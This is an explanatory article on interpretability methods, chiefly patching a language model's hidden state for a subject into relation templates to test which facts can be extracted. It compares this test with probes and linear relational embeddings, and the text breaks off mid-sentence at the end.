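# Testing which facts a language model's representation of a subject yields, by patching it into relation prompts

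## What the test asks and what it can show

Patching a subject into a relation prompt tests which facts a language model can produce from its internal representation of a name. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained machine-learning models. A model turns a name such as "United States" into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. The method takes one of those vectors from its original sentence, inserts it into a second text that states a relation, and checks whether the model then writes the right answer.

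Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Patchscopes*, a post on the Google Research blog, use the official currency of the United States as an example. A researcher runs the model on an ordinary sentence that mentions the country and saves the vector that the model computes for the word "States" at one of its layers. The researcher then runs the model on a separate text, "The official currency of x". When this second computation reaches a chosen layer, the saved vector replaces the one for "x", and from there the model carries on as usual and writes a continuation. If "dollar" turns up in the continuation, the test counts as a success. The second text never mentions America, so anything that pointed to that country came in with the vector. (Whether the answer needed the vector at all is a separate worry, since a model might write "dollar" after almost any prompt about currencies.)

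### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers that each update the vector. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) follows the phrase "United Kingdom" through this process. The hidden states incorporate more context from layer to layer, and the model uses the last layer's state at the final token to predict the next token, which in this example is "is". The model appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure to write whole sentences.

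The layers change the vector by addition. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Each part computes something from the current vector and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state at a position after layer ℓ is therefore a running sum:

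h(ℓ) = e + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

Here e is the token's embedding, and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention and MLP parts of layer k added at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. All layers write into the same vector space, so it is reasonable to copy a state from one layer into another without transforming it, though the layers after that point may not be able to use it.

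Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. In the models discussed here, attention runs only backwards, so the state at a position can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "United States", only the state of "States" can reflect the whole name, so researchers copy the state of a name's last token.

The same rule explains why "x" comes at the end of "The official currency of x". After the patch, the state at that position passes through the remaining layers, and in each of them attention can add information from the words "official currency of". The model then predicts the next token from that position, using the subject from the patched vector and the relation brought in by attention.

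In this test, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (United States, official currency, dollar). The second text, called the relation template, states the relation and has a placeholder token, usually "x", in place of the subject. The attribute is the answer the researcher hopes to see.

### Where the method came from

The test builds on three older techniques. The earliest is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property from a model's vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), attached linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks and found that the classes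 became steadily easier to separate with depth. A probe needs labelled examples and can only choose among the answers in its training data.

Vocabulary projection does not need that training. To make a prediction, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same multiplication to states from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, so the answer can be any token. But the lens can't be used to ask about currency, because it shows what a state suggests about the next token of its own sentence, which after "States" may well be "is" or a comma.

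The test takes its operation from activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made early use of it in language models to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4 and 31.5. To find the components responsible, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set a single neuron or attention head to its value from the "man" run, and measured how far the pronoun probabilities moved. Causal tracing, which applies patching to factual recall, is also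 used to locate causes.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) combined these lines of work. They kept the patch but used it to get a readable answer from a hidden state, by choosing a second prompt that would draw out the information they wanted. They cite a similar earlier method, Future Lens (Pal and colleagues, 2023), which patched states into prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" to recover the words that would come next in the original text. *Patchscopes* added a general scheme in which such methods are different settings of one procedure.

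### The general form

Four choices in the scheme fix the hidden state under study, and five more fix how the researcher decodes it.

| Choice | Symbol | In the currency example |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | S | a sentence that mentions the United States |
| Source position | i | the token "States" |
| Source model | M | the model under study |
| Source layer | ℓ | any layer of that model |
| Relation template | T | "The official currency of x" |
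| Target position | i* | the placeholder "x" |
| Mapping | f | none: the vector goes in unchanged |
| Reading model | M* | the same model |
| Target layer | ℓ* | any layer of the reading model |

If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state in the source run and h*(i*, ℓ*) the one at the placeholder in the template run, the patch is the replacement

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

after which the reading model computes its remaining layers as it normally would. The mapping f matters mostly when the two models differ. To decode next-token predictions from a smaller model with a larger one of the same family, Ghandeharioun and colleagues first fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between their layers.

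Older methods are special cases of this scheme. If the target layer is the last one and f leaves the vector unchanged, the procedure is the logit lens. The wording of the template then doesn't affect the next token, because no attention step remains after the patch to bring in the relation. If the template is the source prompt with random noise added, and the source and target layers are the same, the procedure is causal tracing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that listing the settings is useful because it shows how few of the possible combinations anyone had tried.

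### Contained, extractable, used

If the patched run produces "dollar", this directly supports only the claim that the currency is extractable from the state of "States", meaning that the reading model can produce it from that state by further computation. The claims that the state already contained the currency, and that the model used the currency when it processed the original sentence, each need different evidence.

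"Contained" is slippery because its most precise meaning is nearly empty. In information theory, the information that a hidden state H carries about an attribute A is the amount by which the state reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

I(A; H) = H(A) − H(A | H)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand and H(A | H) what remains once the state is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this measure to grammatical properties and the language model BERT. They proved that, as long as no two inputs give exactly the same vector, BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about such a property as the bare sentence does. Facts about named things behave in much the same way. If every country on a list has one official currency, then a vector that identifies the country leaves no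 uncertainty about the currency, and H(A | H) is zero. An arbitrary serial number for each country would pass this test, though it has nothing to do with money.

A successful patch also does not establish that the model has already looked up the currency and written it into the vector, which is the stronger claim people usually mean when they say that a state contains a fact. The state might carry little more than the identity of the country, and the reading model's later layers might then retrieve "dollar" much as they would after the plain text "The official currency of the United States". Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that the computation after the patch can add information, so the method does not guarantee that everything in the answer was stored in the patched state. It reveals whether the information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation".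 In their appendix they add that a success does not mean the state encodes the attribute explicitly.

Extractability depends on who does the extracting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal account of why, starting from an intercepted message in cipher. By the standard measure the encrypted text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. To an observer who cannot break the cipher it is worth almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

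I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average prediction error (measured in log-probability) that any predictor in V can reach for Y without X, and the second is the lowest it can reach with X. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, which is impossible under the standard measure.

The patch test has an observer of this kind, made up of the template and the reading model's layers above the target layer. The earlier the target layer, the more layers remain to process the state. The test counts right answers and does not estimate Xu and colleagues' quantity, but its results also depend on the observer, so "extractable" means "extractable by this model, with this template, from this layer on". Likewise, a failure shows only that this observer did not extract the attribute. Where attributes became harder to extract from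 late source layers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested that the information might still be present but less accessible.

A successful patch shows that a vector can set off the model's retrieval of a fact, which is a narrower finding than that the vector contains the fact. In their currency experiment with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model could already complete the fact from an ordinary prompt. The experiment therefore tested whether a single vector, removed from its sentence, was enough to start the retrieval. Averaged over source layers, the right currency appeared in about 51 per cent of cases for at least one target layer. Once the patch is in place, nothing more can flow in from the source prompt, so any influence that prompt has on the answer must have come through the one vector.

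The extraction test overwrites the state in the template run, so at most it shows that the state affected what the reading model wrote after "The official currency of x". It doesn't show whether the model *used* the currency in the original sentence, which may have been about baseball, with a next word that didn't depend on any currency. The two questions are easy to confuse because patching is a causal method, and Vig and colleagues used it to find causes. But they overwrote values in the same run whose behaviour they wanted to explain.

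Belinkov describes a main limitation of probes: they can find a property in a model's vectors without showing that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

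The gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses can be wide. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small, two-layer models to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. On the harder versions of the task, probes could recover nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. Yet when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation, the decodable directions did help to determine where attention went. A deletion that has no effect in one place is therefore weak evidence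 that the model never uses the information.

A representation can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the vectors at those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Similarly, a hidden state could matter a great deal to what the model does next even if no template draws the word "dollar" from it. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the state of "States" in the original run and see whether the model continues the sentence differently.

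## Running an extraction step by step

The original extraction experiment ran on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and served both as the model under study and as the reading model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe their settings closely enough for someone else to repeat it. For the currency relation, the procedure comes to this:

```
template = "The official currency of x"

for each (country, currency) in the list of facts:

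    # keep only facts the model can state in plain text
    plain = generate("The official currency of " + country, 20 tokens)
    if currency is not in plain: go to the next fact

    for each of 5 Wikipedia passages that mention the country:
        text = a window of at most 20 tokens around the name
        run the model on text
        save state[s] of the name's last token, for s = 1 ... 28

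        for s = 1 ... 28:                   # source layer
            for t = 1 ... 28:               # target layer
                output = generate(template, 20 tokens,
                                  with state[s] in place of the
                                  state of "x" after layer t)
                hit[text, s, t] = (currency is in output)

            success[text, s] = (at least one t gave a hit)

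accuracy[s] = average of success[text, s] over all texts
```

The open-source Python library obvs has a function that runs every combination of the source and target layers it is given, so researchers don't have to write the inner loops themselves. To use the original scoring, a researcher has to raise the function's default output length from 10 tokens to 20.

### Choosing facts and source texts

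The experiment takes its facts from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). The paper's dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 pairs of subject and attribute, along with sentence templates that have a gap for the subject. The relations differ greatly in size, with mothers listed for 994 people but currencies for only 30 countries. Ghandeharioun and colleagues started from 33 of the relations, 25 factual and 8 about commonsense matters such as the colour of a fruit.

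The researcher then applies the known-facts filter. This means putting the country's name into the template, letting the model continue "The official currency of the United States" for 20 tokens, and keeping the fact if "dollar" appears. Otherwise, the researcher drops the United States from the experiment. Some researchers put a few solved examples before the question to show the model the format. The model then tends to generate more examples after its answer, and one of these might contain the right word by chance. For such prompts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues cut off the output where the model began a new example, then looked for the answer in what remained.

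They also dropped every relation with fewer than 15 examples, because they wanted to compare the method with a classifier that needed training data. This left 12 relations and 1,453 datapoints.

The next step is to find ordinary text that mentions each remaining country. For every fact, Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five passages mentioning the subject from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each passage to a window of random length, at most 20 tokens, that still contained the subject's name. They report that the currency relation ended up with 83 source texts and 14 different currencies. Since each country had at most five texts, the 83 texts cover at least 17 countries.

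Suppose one of the windows for the United States reads "The band toured the United States in the spring". The researcher runs GPT-J on it once and saves the vector for "States" after each of the 28 layers. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so "The band toured the United" can affect these vectors but "in the spring" can't.

The sentence should have nothing to do with money. If it had begun "The dollar is the currency of the United States", attention could have carried the answer into the state of "States" from earlier in the sentence, and the researcher would learn little from a successful patch about what the model retrieves from the name alone. Random sampling makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since Wikipedia has plenty of sentences about sums of money in the United States. A researcher can easily search the words before the name for the answer and discard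 any window that contains it.

Using several texts also guards against a fluke result from one sentence. Hussein and colleagues say they average over five source prompts for this reason. The extra texts don't increase the number of facts tested, though, since five sentences about the United States still test only one currency.

### Patching and generating

The researcher now has 28 vectors for "States" and a template, "The official currency of x". For example, with source layer 10 and target layer 5, the model processes the template normally through its first five layers, after which the position of "x" holds an ordinary state for that letter. The program overwrites this state with the vector from layer 10 of the source run, copying the numbers unchanged, which the literature calls an identity mapping. Layers 6 to 28 then process the new vector as usual.

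The model goes on to write 20 tokens, and these receive no patch of their own. They pass through all 28 layers in the normal way, and above layer 5 their attention can draw on the patched position. (At layers 1 to 5 it can still draw on the original "x", and this leftover influence of the placeholder can matter for longer outputs.)

Overwriting the representation too few times can spoil a run without producing an error message. Most software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, so one overwrite, made while the model processes the template, is enough. Software that recomputes the whole text for every new token has to repeat the overwrite each time. Otherwise, only the first generated token depends directly on the representation of the United States, and the model generates the rest with a plain "x" in the prompt.

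Papers also number layers differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the output of the first layer layer 1, while Hussein and colleagues call it layer 0. Elsewhere, index 0 often means the embedding, before any layer has run. A shift of one layer is easy to miss on a graph, so anyone who compares results across papers or reuses code should check which convention applies. A remark on statistics in the appendix to *Patchscopes* also mentions a 40-layer model, which can't be GPT-J.

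### The cost of a full run

One source text yields 28 vectors, and each goes into 28 target layers, which makes 28 × 28 = 784 generations. The 83 currency texts therefore require 65,072 generations, or about 1.3 million generated tokens. If each of the 1,453 datapoints is one source text, the full experiment took about 1.14 million generations. The source runs take almost no compute by comparison, because one pass per text supplies all 28 vectors.

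Short outputs and a fairly small model keep the computation manageable, but the number of layer pairs grows with the square of the model's depth. The easiest way to reduce the computation is to test fewer pairs. When one model is both source and target, Hussein and colleagues suggest using the same layer for each as a good first try, which needs only 28 generations per text on GPT-J. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) reran the test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, with all the target layers but only source layers 1 to 15. That takes 480 generations per text on Llama, which has 32 layers. They had found in early trials that using every source layer lowered the average, so their figures cover a different range of source layers from those for GPT-J.

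### Where the slot goes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues put the slot last in all their attribute templates, such as "The official currency of x" and "The largest city in x". The patched position therefore both takes in the relation and predicts the first token of the answer. If that token is correct, the subject's vector, placed at this layer, can develop into a prediction of the answer.

*Patchscopes* also mentions a template with the slot in the middle, "The capital of X is". The model predicts from the position of "is", which is unpatched. The country can influence the answer only if attention in some layer above the target layer moves information from "X" to "is". A success therefore shows that the information needed for the answer can reach later tokens from the patched state. This is closer to ordinary prose, where other words usually follow a name.

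The two designs give very different results when the patch is applied after the last layer. With the slot last, the model predicts the first token directly from the patched vector, as in the logit lens. With the slot inside, the patch has no effect because no attention step remains to carry information to "is", so the model writes what it would have written about the letter X. If a slot-inside template stops working when a researcher moves the target layer up, the reason may be that the layers in which "is" would have picked up the country lie below the patch, even if the patched state encodes the country well.

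It also matters whether the relation comes before or after the subject. In "The capital of X is", the patched position can still attend to "The capital of". The layers above the patch could therefore compute the capital at "X" and pass it forward, or pass the country forward and compute the capital at "is". A correct answer is consistent with both. Some templates in the dataset put the subject first, as in "{} plays the sport of", where the braces mark the subject's slot. The patched position then can't attend to the relation, so the model has to combine the subject and relation at later tokens.

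Hernandez and colleagues ran a test similar to the slot-inside test, as a benchmark for a method of editing facts. In one example, GPT-J predicts "trumpet" when given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". They replaced the hidden state at Davis's name with the state for Cat Stevens and checked whether the prediction changed to "guitar". The placeholder here is a real person who plays a different instrument, so a failed patch tends to produce a recognisable wrong answer.

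For extraction, Hussein and colleagues recommend late target positions as a rule of thumb, because these reduce the leftover influence of the placeholder. But even when the slot comes last, only the first generated token is predicted directly from the patched position. "The official currency of the United States" would naturally continue with "is the dollar". If the model does this after a patch, it predicts "is" from the patched position and "dollar" from the position of "the", two tokens later. The template has then in effect become "The official currency of x is the", and attention has to carry information about the country from the slot to the last position. To tell whether an answer came directly from the patched position or through attention from a later one, a researcher has to record how many generated tokens preceded it.

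### What counts as a right answer

Hernandez and colleagues used a strict scoring rule, counting a prediction as correct only if the model's most probable next token was the first token of the attribute. This works for templates that stop just before the answer, such as "Miles Davis plays the". With "The official currency of x", a model that continued with "is the dollar" would fail, even though it continues the same way when it reads the country's name in plain text. Strict scoring therefore requires a longer template, such as "The official currency of x is the", where x no longer comes last.

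Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a more lenient rule. A source text passes at a given source layer if the right answer appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. They chose 20 tokens to limit computation while leaving enough room for a fluent answer.

One run in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference slides passes only when the longer output is checked. The source text contains the words "included returning Thurman Munson to the team's every", and the template is "In their sport, the position played by x". Munson was a catcher. The patched model continued with "the Yankees' catcher, was the most important position on the field", and then wrote that he was the catcher. This fails under the strict rule because the first token is "the". It passes under the lenient rule, which seems right, since the model has plainly picked up who Munson was. However,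 the first "catcher" is part of a phrase identifying Munson, which the model wrote before stating his position.

This suggests that the two rules measure different things. Under strict scoring, the model has to get from the patched vector to the answer in a single pass through its layers. Over 20 tokens, it can first write something about the subject and then continue from its own words. In another run from the slides, the researchers took a vector from a sentence about Cape Town and patched it into "The latitude and longitude of X" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model. The model wrote ", South Africa is:" and then gave a latitude of about 28.6 degrees south. That is wrong for Cape Town, which lies near 34 degrees south, but it falls within South Africa, the country the model had just named. In the currency test, a model that first wrote "America" could similarly use that word to reach "dollar". The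 patched vector would still have started the process, but the output would show only that it supplied the name of the country.

The lenient rule also depends on string matching. Li and colleagues, who followed the same rule, ignored case. If the stored answer is "euro", a plain search of this kind accepts any output containing "European". If the answer is "dollar", it accepts "Its currency is not the dollar". Matching whole words fixes the first problem, but someone has to read a sample of the outputs to catch the second.

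Li and colleagues point out that when models trained to follow instructions answer in plain text, a wordy one may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. The known-facts filter also relies on plain-text answers, so it could discard facts that a wordy model has learned well.

The rule is also lenient because it requires success at only one target layer, which gives every state in GPT-J 28 attempts and so inflates the score. In Li and colleagues' currency results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.31 when any target layer could supply the answer, and 0.09 when they patched only from layer 15 into the first layer. The difference may partly reflect the choice of source layer, because the lower score uses only one and the higher score averages over fifteen.

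If the program saves the full text of all 784 outputs for each source text, the researcher can apply either rule after the run, or look at single pairs of layers. In their appendix, Ghandeharioun and colleagues plot a separate success rate for every pair of source and target layers.

### What the known-facts filter buys

Without the filter, a patch might fail simply because GPT-J can't name the currency. The filter mostly rules this out, because GPT-J has already produced the answer from the same wording, within the same 20 tokens, with only the country's name in the slot. If it can't do so from the patched vector, the problem lies in the vector, the choice of layers or how the placeholder behaves. The filter also sets a ceiling for the patched score, because the model's plain-text score on the remaining facts is 100 per cent by construction.

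Because of the filter, the experiment doesn't test facts the model fails to state. Suppose GPT-J does not write "dong" when asked in plain text for the currency of Vietnam. The filter then excludes Vietnam, even though a vector for "Vietnam" might still lead to "dong" at one of the 28 target layers. That would be an interesting result, since it would suggest that the model can reach a fact it doesn't normally express. The 51 per cent accuracy for currencies is therefore a share of only the currencies GPT-J can already name. It doesn't estimate how many currencies the model has learned, and it can't be used to argue that a model has no hidden knowledge beyond what it says. To study the excluded facts, a researcher would have to run them as a separate group and would need some way to tell a retrieved answer from a lucky one.

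Because the filter depends on the model, it also leaves different models with different tests. In Hernandez and colleagues' counts, GPT-J named the right chief executive for about 90 companies, the smaller GPT-2 XL for about 15 and LLaMA 13B for about 156. These counts use the paper's stricter scoring and prompts with solved examples before the question (five for LLaMA 13B, eight for the other models). If each model were tested on its own list, GPT-2 XL would be tested on only about 15 companies, which are probably the famous ones, so a higher score for it would not show that its hidden states are easier to use. A fair comparison would use only facts that all the models can state.

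Passing the filter does not prove that the model knows the fact, either. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have learned where the author was born, or it may only have a tendency to place people with Swedish-sounding names in Sweden. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work on factual recall had treated as known. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because their subjects were too obscure. (The two groups may overlap.)

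This matters for extraction because a shortcut can still produce the correct answer after patching. If GPT-J writes "dollar" for a country mainly because "dollar" is a common word after "official currency", the country passes the filter and may then pass the patched test for the same reason.

Saynova and colleagues propose a stricter selection, in which the answer must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. This removes many guesses. They also exclude answers that overlap with the subject's name, answers that can be guessed from a person's name, and answers that the prompt's wording favours regardless of the subject. They use Wikipedia page views as a rough sign of whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact. For the currency test, this would mean asking about the United States in several ways and checking what the model writes when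 the prompt names no country.

The stricter selection leaves far fewer facts. Saynova and colleagues searched seven relations and found 191 facts that GPT-2 XL appeared to recall exactly, and 580 for Llama 2 7B. A relation that starts with 30 countries could easily shrink to a handful, too few to estimate accuracy at each layer. For a relation that small, it may be more practical to keep the simple filter, mark the answers that look like shortcuts, and score them separately.

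## How the test compares with trained probes and linear readouts

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states they had patched. Each probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies the subject's vector by a set of weights for every possible answer, turns the totals into probabilities and picks the most probable answer. They trained a separate probe for each relation and each source layer of GPT-J. Patching and probing start from the same vector, so the comparison shows which method gets more facts out of it.

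### The 2024 results

The comparison covered the 12 relations and 1,453 datapoints that remained after filtering. Ghandeharioun and colleagues evaluated the probes with three-fold cross-validation. They split the data into three parts and tested on each part after training on the other two. For both methods, they averaged accuracy over the source layers.

The table shows eight of the 12 relations. The figures after ± are standard deviations across source layers. The counts of subjects and answers come from Hernandez and colleagues' lists, before any filtering.

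| Relation | Subjects | Different answers | Probe (%) | Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company CEO | 298 | 287 | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 |
| Task done by tool | 52 | 51 | 10.1 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 13.2 |
| Food from country | 30 | 26 | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 |
| Country currency | 30 | 23 | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 |
| Fruit outside colour | 30 | 9 | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 |
| Substance phase | 50 | 3 | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 |
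| Object superclass | 76 | 10 | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 |
| Star constellation | 362 | 31 | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 |

The patch did significantly better on the first six relations and significantly worse on object superclass (the kind of thing an object is). Ghandeharioun and colleagues found no significant difference for star constellations or for the four relations left out of the table, where the gaps ranged from less than one point to about eight points.

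They used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the two methods at each source layer and measures how large the average difference is compared with its variation. Because they ran 12 tests, they lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.004. All six wins had p-values below 0.00001.

Those tiny p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The test counts each layer as a separate sample, but neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and every layer is tested on the same facts. The result shows that the gap was consistent across GPT-J's layers. Testing whether it would recur with other companies or countries would require treating each company or country as one sample.

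The printed statistics also contain some small errors. For athletes' positions, the appendix reports t = −2.066 and p = 0.049, which fits a test on about 27 layers. With 40 layers, p would be about 0.046, so the appendix's mention of a 40-layer model is probably a mistake. For star constellations, the t-value is negative, which should mean that the probe did better, but the patch has the higher average. The main text and the appendix also give different averages for object superclass, 65.6 against 54.8 in one and 68.9 against 55.7 in the other. These errors don't change the count of six wins and one loss.

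### How fair the comparison was

The scoring was more lenient for the patch than for the probe. Under the lenient rule, the patch had 28 attempts, one for each target layer, while the probe had one prediction. Hernandez and colleagues list only 23 different currencies, so a probe with 28 predictions could have covered every currency in its training set. The patch's 28 attempts are less of an advantage than that, since the reading model doesn't choose from a fixed list and nearby target layers probably produce similar text. But the lenient rule matters a lot when there are few possible answers. A patched run that produced "solid, liquid or gas" would pass for any substance, and the patch scored highest on substance phase.

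The probe could choose only from a fixed list of answers, which limited its score regardless of what GPT-J's vectors encoded. Hernandez and colleagues list 24 countries with 24 different capitals, so holding out a country for testing also removes its capital from the options. Adding countries wouldn't help, because each has its own capital. In the appendix to *Patchscopes*, the probe scores 0 per cent on capitals and the patch scores 61.6 per cent. The probe also scores zero on six other relations, including largest cities and people's fathers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of training examples and left all seven relations out of the main comparison.

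That was fair to the probe, but the same problem affects four of the six wins. Nearly every company on the list has its own chief executive, and a probe can't name one who is missing from its training data. Tools, foods and, to a lesser extent, currencies have the same problem. Only fruit colours and substance phases have several subjects for each answer, and for substance phases the lenient rule favoured the patch.

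The training sets were also very small. Six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 datapoints, which leaves at most 26 for training, and each of GPT-J's vectors contains 4,096 numbers. With so many weights to set and so few examples, a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and learn nothing that carries over to new subjects. A fairer version would use relations with many subjects per answer, keep all the texts about one subject in the same fold, and give the patch a single target layer chosen on other facts. (If texts about Canada appeared in both training and test sets, the probe could learn to recognise Canada and repeat its currency.)

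Even then, the two methods would measure different things. A probe tests whether the vectors encode the attribute in a regular way, while the patch tests whether the rest of the model can get from the vector to the attribute. If the vector for "States" carried only the identity of the country, the patch could still produce "dollar", but a probe trained on other countries would have no basis for predicting it unless the vectors of countries that use dollars had something in common. The 33-point gap for currencies is what one would expect if much of the retrieval happens after the patch, though the uneven scoring would also produce a gap.

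What the comparison does establish is more practical. The patch found attributes without training data or a fixed list of answers.

### Linear relational embeddings

A linear readout can also come from the model itself, and then it isn't limited to a fixed list of answers. Hernandez and colleagues built one by approximating what the model does between the subject and the answer. When GPT-J processes "Miles Davis plays the", its layers turn the hidden state s at the end of the name into the final vector that predicts "trumpet". If F stands for that whole computation, then close to any particular state s₀ it behaves almost like a straight line:

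F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight subjects of the same relation, such as eight musicians, and averaged the results:

W = mean of J(i)

b = mean of [F(s(i)) − J(i)s(i)]

LRE(s) = βWs + b

A linear relational embedding (LRE) uses one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation. Multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

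Hernandez and colleagues measured an LRE's faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model rank the same next token first. They tested only subjects for which the model answers correctly. Faithfulness was above 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations. On GPT-J it was 88 per cent for capitals, 85 for object superclass and 58 for currencies. A linear regression trained on eight examples was less faithful, so the model's derivatives add information that the examples alone don't provide.

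The scaling factor β corrects for W underestimating how much the output changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues think this happens because the model rescales its vectors at several points. In the four relations for which they report it, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change. They set β to 2.25 for all relations on GPT-J, which gave an average faithfulness of 59 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when β was 1.

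An LRE can achieve some of that faithfulness without using the subject. With β at zero, it gives the same answer for every subject, and it still matched GPT-J 17 per cent of the time. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that scores can be inflated when the model and the linear map repeatedly default to the same token. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Two relations about the years presidents were born or elected scored 100 per cent because the model and the map both predicted a blank space before the year. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

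A faithful map may also be less specific than the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked well outside their own relation, in several cases with more than 70 per cent accuracy. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were partly interchangeable. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because words such as "tall" and "tallest" often start with the same token. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps pick out broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than individual relations.

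### The attribute lens

An LRE for a relation can be applied to any hidden state in any text, a method Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. It works like the logit lens, except that the state passes through the LRE before the unembedding matrix, so the output shows candidates for the attribute rather than the next word. For "Bill Bradley was a", one lens gives the sport Bradley played and another gives the university he attended.

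In the general scheme of *Patchscopes*, the attribute lens has the last layer as its target layer and the LRE as its mapping f. The mapping supplies the relation, and the wording of the template has no effect. The patch test instead leaves the vector unchanged and takes the relation from the template.

Hernandez and colleagues tried the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. One kind of prompt contained a false sentence twice, for example that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then began it a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was correct 2 per cent of the time. When they applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, its top token was correct for 54 per cent of the prompts, and the right answer was among its top three for 71 per cent. For prompts that contained the falsehood once, followed by an instruction to repeat it exactly,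 the lens was correct 63 per cent of the time and the model 3 per cent. So the lens can decode "London" from the state at "England" even when the model outputs "Oslo".

### A fact the linear map misses

The LRE fails almost completely on company chief executives, matching GPT-J's answer for about 6 per cent of companies. GPT-J itself can name the chief executives of dozens of companies. No other linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried did better, and trying other layers and other sets of eight examples didn't help. They concluded that the model retrieves these names in a more complicated, non-linear way, perhaps because there are too many names for one layer to encode linearly.

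The patch extracted the right chief executive in 47.8 per cent of cases. It is tempting to set this beside the 6 per cent and say that the patch is eight times as good, but the two figures measure different things:

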